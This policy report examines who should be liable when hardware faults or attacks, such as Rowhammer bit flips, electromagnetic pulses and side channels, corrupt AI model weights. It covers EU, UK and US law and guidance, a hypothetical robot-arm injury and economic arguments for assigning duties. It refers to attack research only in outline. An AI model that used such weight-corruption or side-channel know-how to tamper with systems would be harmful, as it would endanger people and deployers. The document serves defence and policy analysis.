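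### When a defective product harms someone

The Product Liability Directive replaces EU rules from 1985. Older products stay under the 1985 rules unless a substantial modification or update brings them under the new directive, according to Product Law Perspective (2026).

Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a manufacturer can be liable even if it was not careless. The injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public is entitled to expect. A security weakness can be a defect, for example if the product fails a cybersecurity requirement that matters for safety.

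Warnings don't make an otherwise defective product safe, so NVIDIA's advice to switch on ECC would not be a complete defence if a court found one of its GPUs defective. However, courts also consider how a manufacturer presents its product.

The Directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, but does not treat information as one. It treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. A court would probably see a working model as part of an AI system, although a supplier might argue that a file of weights is information because it is a list of numbers.

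Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a product it sells can be liable for defects in that software. It is less clear whether the exemption covers suppliers such as Meta and Alibaba, which give weights away but also run large businesses. The Directive can cover products that a company gives away as part of its business, and not every licence for open weights meets the usual definition of open source.

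According to *EU Product Liability Directive 101*, the maker of a defective component can be liable along with the maker of the finished product. A GPU, a memory chip or a model could be such a component. The component's maker can escape liability by showing that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the product maker's instructions.

An attack by an outsider doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. gdpr.blog.hu's *Product liability cybersecurity vulnerability as defectiveness of a product* (2024) discusses the Directive's example of a third party who exploits a weakness in a product. The victim still has to show that the product was defective, and a successful attack doesn't prove this by itself, because the public may not expect a product to withstand every attacker.

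Under the Directive, people can claim compensation for injuries and for damage to private property or private data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses or property used only for work. A company that loses customers because someone corrupted its chatbot therefore has to rely on its contracts or on other national laws.

### Standards and official guidance

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary. ETSI, a European standards organisation, published a standard based on it in April 2025 and later turned that into a full European standard, EN 304 223. The code and the ETSI standard each have 13 principles and assign tasks to "developers", who create or adapt a model, and "system operators", who use it on their own infrastructure. A model supplier is a developer, and a deployer may be a developer, a system operator or both.

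Developers have to publish hashes so that others can verify a model's files, and system operators have to watch for unexpected changes in the model's behaviour, which might reveal a badly corrupted model. The UK government says AI needs its own code because of threats such as poisoned data and hidden instructions in a model's input. None of the code's 13 principles deals specifically with hardware faults or side channels. ETSI discussed hardware separately in a 2022 report, *The Role of Hardware in Security of AI*, which sets no requirements.

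The OWASP AI Exchange, a free guide from a non-profit organisation for software security, directly covers runtime integrity in an entry on attackers who change a model's parameters in a live system. The main remedies it lists are ordinary ones such as access control, checksums and encryption for stored parameters, along with trusted execution environments. The entry doesn't single out bit flips. A neighbouring entry on stealing a running model lists side channels, including response times, power use and electromagnetic emissions.

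In December 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft profile that applies the general security goals of its Cybersecurity Framework to AI. Two of these goals are relevant to a running model: protecting data while a program uses it, and monitoring hardware and running programs for signs of trouble. NIST is also developing "control overlays", which select and adapt measures from its catalogue of security controls for particular uses of AI. Its August 2025 plan for these overlays covers organisations that use generative AI, predictive AI or agents, as well as AI developers.

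NIST's catalogue of security controls has one control for electromagnetic emissions that leak information and another for electromagnetic pulses that damage equipment. Neither belongs to NIST's standard sets for ordinary systems, and the second isn't designed for a small coil that changes a number without damaging the chip. NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning mentions Rowhammer and electromagnetic side channels, but as ways to copy a model.

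*Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), by the National Security Agency and partner agencies in the US and abroad, gives the clearest US guidance on side channels. It advises organisations that run models developed by someone else to protect stored weights from emissions and side channels where feasible, and to use checksums to verify a system's files before and during use.

| Document | Hardware faults | Side channels |
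|---|---|---|
| UK code and ETSI standard | No specific principle | No specific principle |
| OWASP AI Exchange | Covers changed parameters in a live system, but not bit flips specifically | Named as a way to steal a model |
| NIST control catalogue | Names pulses that damage equipment | Names electromagnetic emissions |
| NIST attack taxonomy | Names Rowhammer as a way to copy a model | Named as a way to copy a model |
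| *Deploying AI Systems Securely* | General checks of integrity | Named for stored weights |

None of these documents binds a private company by itself. A contract can make them binding, and a court might use them to judge whether a company took reasonable care.

### US state laws on the largest models

The US has no federal law comparable to the AI Act, but two states have passed laws on the most powerful models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10^26 calculations.

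These companies must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised "modification or transfer". Because it mentions modification, this law comes closer to addressing runtime integrity than the EU's code of practice, which concentrates on access and copying. But companies only have to describe their approach and follow it, and the law doesn't specify any checks on weights in memory.

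Companies must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. These include unauthorised changes to a frontier model's weights that lead to death or injury. A deliberate bit flip in memory that caused such harm seems to qualify, although the law doesn't distinguish between the stored file and the copy in use. An attack that only made the model give worse answers would not qualify under this definition.

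New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Both laws concern the companies that develop these models and create no general security duties for deployers or chipmakers.

### A robot injures an operator

Suppose a factory in the EU buys a new robot arm in March 2027. A small AI model running on a computing board inside the robot controls the arm's movements. In October, someone opens the robot and uses a coil to send a pulse into the board while the model loads. The arm later swings into an operator and breaks their shoulder. The model file still passes its signature check. Horvath and colleagues produced similar arm movements in the laboratory.

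The AI Act's high-risk duties don't apply in October 2027, and most of them would not apply to the robot directly even after August 2028. The Omnibus moved machinery to a list of products that mainly follow their own sector's rules, so Articles 15, 25 and 26 no longer cover it. By 2 August 2028, the Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect Article 15 and the AI Act's rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reporting.

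Articles 25 and 26 are not on the list of rules to carry over. Unless the Commission goes further, the AI Act will not give the robot maker a right to a written agreement with the board maker or the model supplier, or require the factory to suspend use of a dangerous robot. National workplace law would still require the factory to protect its staff.

It is also unclear whether the new requirements would cover this robot, because they will apply only to high-risk AI. The Omnibus excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of automation but includes AI whose failure would endanger people. A model that can swing an arm into someone seems to be included. However, the machine must also be of a type that requires an outside safety assessment. The Machinery Regulation requires one for certain self-learning systems that perform safety functions, and a model that only moves parts may not be one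 of them.

The Machinery Regulation's general rules, which apply from January 2027, give a clearer answer. A fault in a control system's hardware must not lead to a hazardous situation. External radiation must not interfere with the machine, and the control system must withstand reasonably foreseeable attacks by outsiders. FATCAT appeared in November 2026, before the robot went on sale, which weakens any argument by the robot maker that an attack with a coil was unforeseeable. The rule on hardware faults is harder to escape, because it applies whatever caused the fault. A separate controller that limits the arm's speed and position might have satisfied that rule.

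Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a robot sold in March 2027 is normally subject only to the reporting duties. The manufacturer must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning that someone exploited a weakness in the robot. It won't send one for an accident caused by an attack if everyone takes the accident for an ordinary malfunction.

The operator can claim compensation under the Product Liability Directive, but the strength of the claim depends on whom it is against:

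| Party | Why it might be liable | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Robot maker | Simple limits on the arm's movements could have prevented the injury | It may argue that the public doesn't expect a robot to withstand someone who opens it |
| Board maker | The board used corrupted data without reporting an error | It may blame the robot's design, or show that it did not sell the board for safety-critical use |
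| Model supplier | A different model design might have tolerated the fault | The weights were correct when the supplier delivered them |
| Factory | It controlled who could get near the robot | The Directive covers manufacturers and sellers, so national workplace law applies instead |
| Attacker | The attacker deliberately tampered with the robot | The operator may never learn who it was |

The claim against the robot maker looks strongest because the attacker's involvement does not reduce what the maker owes. If the board maker is also liable, the operator can demand the full amount from either company, and the two can then divide the cost.

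Proof is a bigger problem, because restarting the robot loads correct weights and removes the evidence of the fault. Under the Directive, courts can order manufacturers to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect after an obvious malfunction in ordinary circumstances, or when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely. An arm that suddenly hits someone is an obvious malfunction. But the operator might have an easier case if nobody discovers the attack, because the robot maker would use evidence of the pulse to argue that the circumstances were not ordinary.

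In the US, the operator would usually receive workers' compensation without proving anyone was at fault. In return, the operator normally couldn't sue the employer, but could still sue the robot maker under state law. That suit might depend on whether the attack was foreseeable, because a deliberate act by an outsider sometimes relieves a manufacturer of liability. The California and New York laws would not help, since the robot's model is far too small to count as a frontier model.

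## Where should responsibility fall?

On a shared cloud GPU, most of the responsibility should fall on the host, because the host can prevent most attacks there at the lowest cost. The same reasoning places responsibility elsewhere for robots and for closed weights on a customer's server. The main options are to hold deployers and hosts, hardware makers, or model suppliers responsible, or to divide the duties among them by contract or regulation.

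### The cheapest way to avoid harm

Economists often recommend placing liability on the "least cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply, as the Cato Institute's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users' Securities Violations* explains. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi made this idea central to the economic study of law in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970).

Suppose 1,000 firms share a host's GPUs, and each can expect to lose $50 a year to attacks, or $50,000 in total. The host could prevent these losses for $20,000 a year, while each firm could protect itself for $100. If the host has to pay for the losses, it will spend $20,000 to avoid paying $50,000. If the firms bear the losses, none of them will spend $100 to avoid losing $50, so the attacks continue.

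In theory, the firms could each pay the host $20 to fix the problem. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining costs nothing, people will reach the cheapest solution whoever is liable. *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a steam train that sets fire to a farmer's crops. If the cheapest precaution is to plant clover, which burns less easily, a liable railway could pay the farmer to plant it. Customers of a shared GPU can't easily make such a deal. They don't know each other, each would gain by letting the others pay, and they may not know that error correction (ECC) is off.

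A party also needs to know whether a precaution is worth taking. In 1972, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed placing liability on whoever is best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the result. For Rowhammer, different parties hold this knowledge. The hardware maker knows most about the memory, the host knows how much ECC slows its machines, and the deployer knows how much damage a wrong answer would do.

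The answer also depends on the type of harm. The Cato Institute argues that AI companies are unlikely to be the least-cost avoiders (the parties that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost) when customers use their tools to break securities law. Logue argues in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* that for physical injuries, the companies that make and deploy AI are the least-cost avoiders among the parties that liability can influence.

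### Deployers and hosts

Deployers and hosts choose the hardware, its settings and who shares it. This is a strong argument for holding hosts responsible, but a weaker one for deployers, because a deployer on a shared card usually can't change the ECC setting or read the error counts.

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) uses a theoretical model to compare liability for AI developers and operators. In the model, holding operators liable can be desirable only if it leads them to monitor the AI. The model covers false statements by AI, not hardware, but the same condition makes sense here. Liability would give a host a reason to read its error counts, but a small deployer without access to them would have little to monitor.

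Liability could still encourage a small firm to pay for a whole card or choose a more careful host. But the firm can only choose well if hosts disclose their settings. It may also be unable to pay for serious damage, which weakens the deterrent and leaves the victim without compensation. It would be reasonable to expect the firm to follow published advice and ask its host about ECC and card sharing, but not to verify the answers.

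### Hardware makers

Hardware makers know details about their products that customers can't look up. For example, researchers had to infer from experiments how NVIDIA's error-correcting code works and how many rows the memory's built-in Rowhammer defence tracks. Only hardware makers can change the silicon, and one change to a design protects everyone who buys it.

A commenter on *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* argues that when users make mistakes, changing the product once often costs less than requiring every user to be careful all the time. The commenter thinks this argument is weaker for deliberate misuse, because an attacker can adapt to a finished design. Researchers using Rowhammer, for example, got past ECC within a year of NVIDIA recommending it as a defense.

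If hardware makers had to pay for every attack, prices would also rise for people who don't need the protection. Someone who uses a graphics card only for games at home gains little from memory that resists attacks by other customers. The host knows which of its cards are shared by strangers, so it can pay for protection only where it is useful.

A narrower duty would suit hardware makers better. They could test their products against known attacks, publish the results and fix flaws in their drivers. Keeping the details of their defences secret may do more to keep customers uninformed than to stop a skilled attacker. Makers might object that publishing those details would help attackers, but researchers found a way around the built-in Rowhammer defence without having them.

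### Model suppliers

Model suppliers can publish hashes for each converted format of the weights and choose designs that tolerate faults. Design can matter a great deal. In the FATCAT tests, Gemma survived many faults of a kind that ruined Llama.

It is less clear that suppliers have special knowledge of which weights matter most. Anyone with an open model's file can identify them, as SBFA did within minutes. A supplier has this knowledge to itself only if it keeps the weights secret.

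A supplier of open weights has no contact with most users and can't correct a copy in the memory of someone else's machine. If it had to pay for every hardware fault on users' machines, it could do little to reduce the risk except stop releasing weights.

A negligence rule would be less strict on suppliers, because it makes a company liable only if it failed to take reasonable care. The legal scholar Ramakrishnan gives a qualified defence of this rule for developing and releasing foundation models, the large general-purpose models that many products depend on. Publishing extra hashes takes little effort, so a court might eventually consider it part of reasonable care. A supplier that had published them would probably not be liable for a host's failure to turn on ECC.

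### What 272 experts thought

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) reports how 272 experts divided responsibility for 24 AI risks among seven groups. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. Experts rated only risks they knew about, and 103 listed AI security vulnerabilities as an area of expertise.

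The study's definition of responsibility has three parts:

- obligation, or how far a group should lead efforts to deal with the risk;
- capability, or whether it has the necessary skills and resources;
- causal influence, or how far it causes or contributes to the harm.

For hardware attacks, these three parts can point to different parties. If a host rents out vulnerable cards with ECC off, the hardware maker is best able to improve the memory, but the host's choice contributes more directly to the harm. The experts gave a single score for all three parts, so the results don't show which part mattered most to them.

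The scores ran from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). The median score was 4 or 5 for general-purpose AI developers on nearly all the risks, and for governments, regulators and standards bodies on most of them. Members of the public affected by AI mostly received 2 or 3. Infrastructure providers, which include cloud companies, scored comparatively low.

The experts agreed that developers were primarily responsible for AI security vulnerabilities and gave users much lower scores, according to NHI Mgmt Group's *MIT's AI risk study exposes the developer accountability gap*. Saeri and colleagues counted a result as a consensus only if at least 90% of the scores were within one point of the median.

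One expert called this view "wrong-headed" because the vulnerability is in the system around the model, and "no system is expected to secure itself". This expert would hold the deployer responsible, even when the deployer is a developer running its own model as a service. NHI Mgmt Group similarly objects that developers don't control what happens once a system is running, though its concern is AI agents.

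The objection fits hardware attacks well, since the supplier's file can be perfect while the host's memory is faulty. It goes too far if it means suppliers have no duties, because a model's design affects how much damage a fault does.

This result is weak evidence about who should prevent bit flips. The category is much broader than hardware attacks and covers vulnerabilities in AI systems, software development tools and hardware. The comments that Saeri and colleagues reprint for it discuss matters such as prompts, software and criminals' tools, but not hardware faults. The study also has no separate group for hardware makers, and it groups companies that provide computing power with those that provide data.

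An expert discussing a different risk, discrimination by AI, argued that infrastructure providers are responsible partly because they decide which checks customers can buy and at what price. This argument may be more useful here because it also applies to a cloud company that offers a card without an ECC setting.

More data would not settle all of these disagreements. Saeri and colleagues describe disputes over responsibility as largely about values, such as how much weight to give direct and distant causes.

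### Dividing the duties

Cloud computing offers a precedent for sharing responsibility. Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026) says that early cloud customers didn't know whether they or the provider would be liable for a breach. The industry decided that both had duties and divided the tasks between them.

The danger is what Saeri and colleagues call an "accountability sink", in which many parties share a responsibility and none acts on it. This could easily happen with checks on weights in memory, because the supplier could provide the hashes, the deployer could run the check, and the host could build it into its service. Each might expect another to act.

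The industry coalition CoSAI tries to prevent such gaps with its AI Shared Responsibility Framework, which names exactly one responsible party for each component of an AI system. A proposal from one of its working groups, *Shared Responsibility Model for AI*, makes service providers responsible for everything from the infrastructure to the finished application. It makes model suppliers responsible for documenting a model's origin, testing it for weaknesses and making required disclosures. Under this division, service providers would be responsible for checking weights in memory.

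Naming one party per component may not be enough, because some defences need two parties. A host can switch on ECC only if the hardware maker has built it in. Naming one party for each task would be clearer. The hardware maker would provide ECC, and the host would switch it on and tell customers that it is on.

Contracts can set out these tasks when the parties know each other and have some bargaining power. A small firm usually has to accept a cloud company's standard terms, and a worker injured by a robot has no contract with the company that made its chip. Regulation is more useful in these cases.

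The US government could designate AI infrastructure a critical sector, as it has energy and water. The advocacy group ARI (2026) argues that existing rules don't adequately manage risks across the whole sector, and that the designation would improve coordination. It could help hosts share warnings about attacks, but it wouldn't settle who is responsible for switching on ECC.

### Three deployments

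| Deployment and harm | Who can avoid it most cheaply | What others should do |
|---|---|---|
| Shared cloud GPU: another customer corrupts the model | Host | Hardware maker publishes test results and fixes its driver; deployer asks about ECC and sharing |
| Closed weights on a customer's server: a fault corrupts the model | Customer, or the company that manages its machines | Supplier provides hashes and specifies suitable hardware |
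| Closed weights on a customer's server: the customer steals the model | Customer, by not stealing it | Supplier inspects the machines and sets penalties |
| Edge robot: a fault makes an arm hit someone | Robot manufacturer | Board maker adds integrity checks; owner controls access to the robot |

Theft of closed weights shows a limit of the principle. The customer can avoid the theft at no cost, but liability won't deter a customer who expects to get away with it. If stealing a model is worth $5 million and the supplier has a 10% chance of finding out, the penalty has to exceed $50 million to make the theft unprofitable:

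$5 million ÷ 0.10 = $50 million

Inspections that raised the chance to 50% would reduce the necessary penalty to $10 million. So the supplier has to take precautions even though the customer would be at fault. The supplier also decides whether to put its most valuable model on someone else's premises.

The cheapest precaution for the robot may be a simple controller, separate from the chip and the model, that rejects sudden or impossible movements. It would have blocked many of the dangerous movements in the FATCAT experiments. The robot's manufacturer can add one to every unit, and it also protects against software bugs and accidental faults.

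Logue's proposal would go further and make manufacturers and deployers pay for all physical injuries that arise from the use of AI, whether or not they were careless. An injured worker would then not have to prove that a pulse had corrupted the weights, which is hard to do once the robot has restarted. Unlike the worker, the manufacturer can spread the cost over all its sales, which is a reason to hold it liable even when somebody deliberately attacked the robot, though that may seem harsh. An owner who gets hurt while trying to remove a robot's restrictions has a much weaker claim, since the owner could have left the robot alone.

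### Insurance, ratings and disclosure

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the Delphi study, lists mandatory insurance and transparency requirements among the rules that could give AI companies better incentives. It doesn't apply them to hardware attacks, where they would have different strengths.

Insurers normally set prices using past losses, but there is no public record of a hardware attack on an AI model in real use. They could still require precautions such as ECC, separate cards for each customer and stored error logs. The logs would also help them decide whether to pay a claim. Without logs, an insurer could attribute a wrong answer to the model's ordinary mistakes.

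A security rating would let small deployers compare cards without understanding how memory works. An independent laboratory could test each card against known attacks. Attacks on the A6000 improved greatly between 2025 and 2026, so a rating might soon be out of date. Each rating would need to show its date, and the laboratory would need to retest cards regularly.

Mandatory disclosure would probably be the cheapest of the three to introduce. It could require hosts to tell customers, before they sign a contract, the GPU model, the type of memory, whether ECC is on and whether other customers share the card. This would also make it fairer to hold deployers responsible for their choice of host.

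Disclosing these settings could help attackers choose targets, which is why the GPUBreach paper does not name the clouds that left ECC off. But an attacker can rent a GPU and check whether ECC is on. Regulators could give hosts a few months to change their settings before requiring disclosure.
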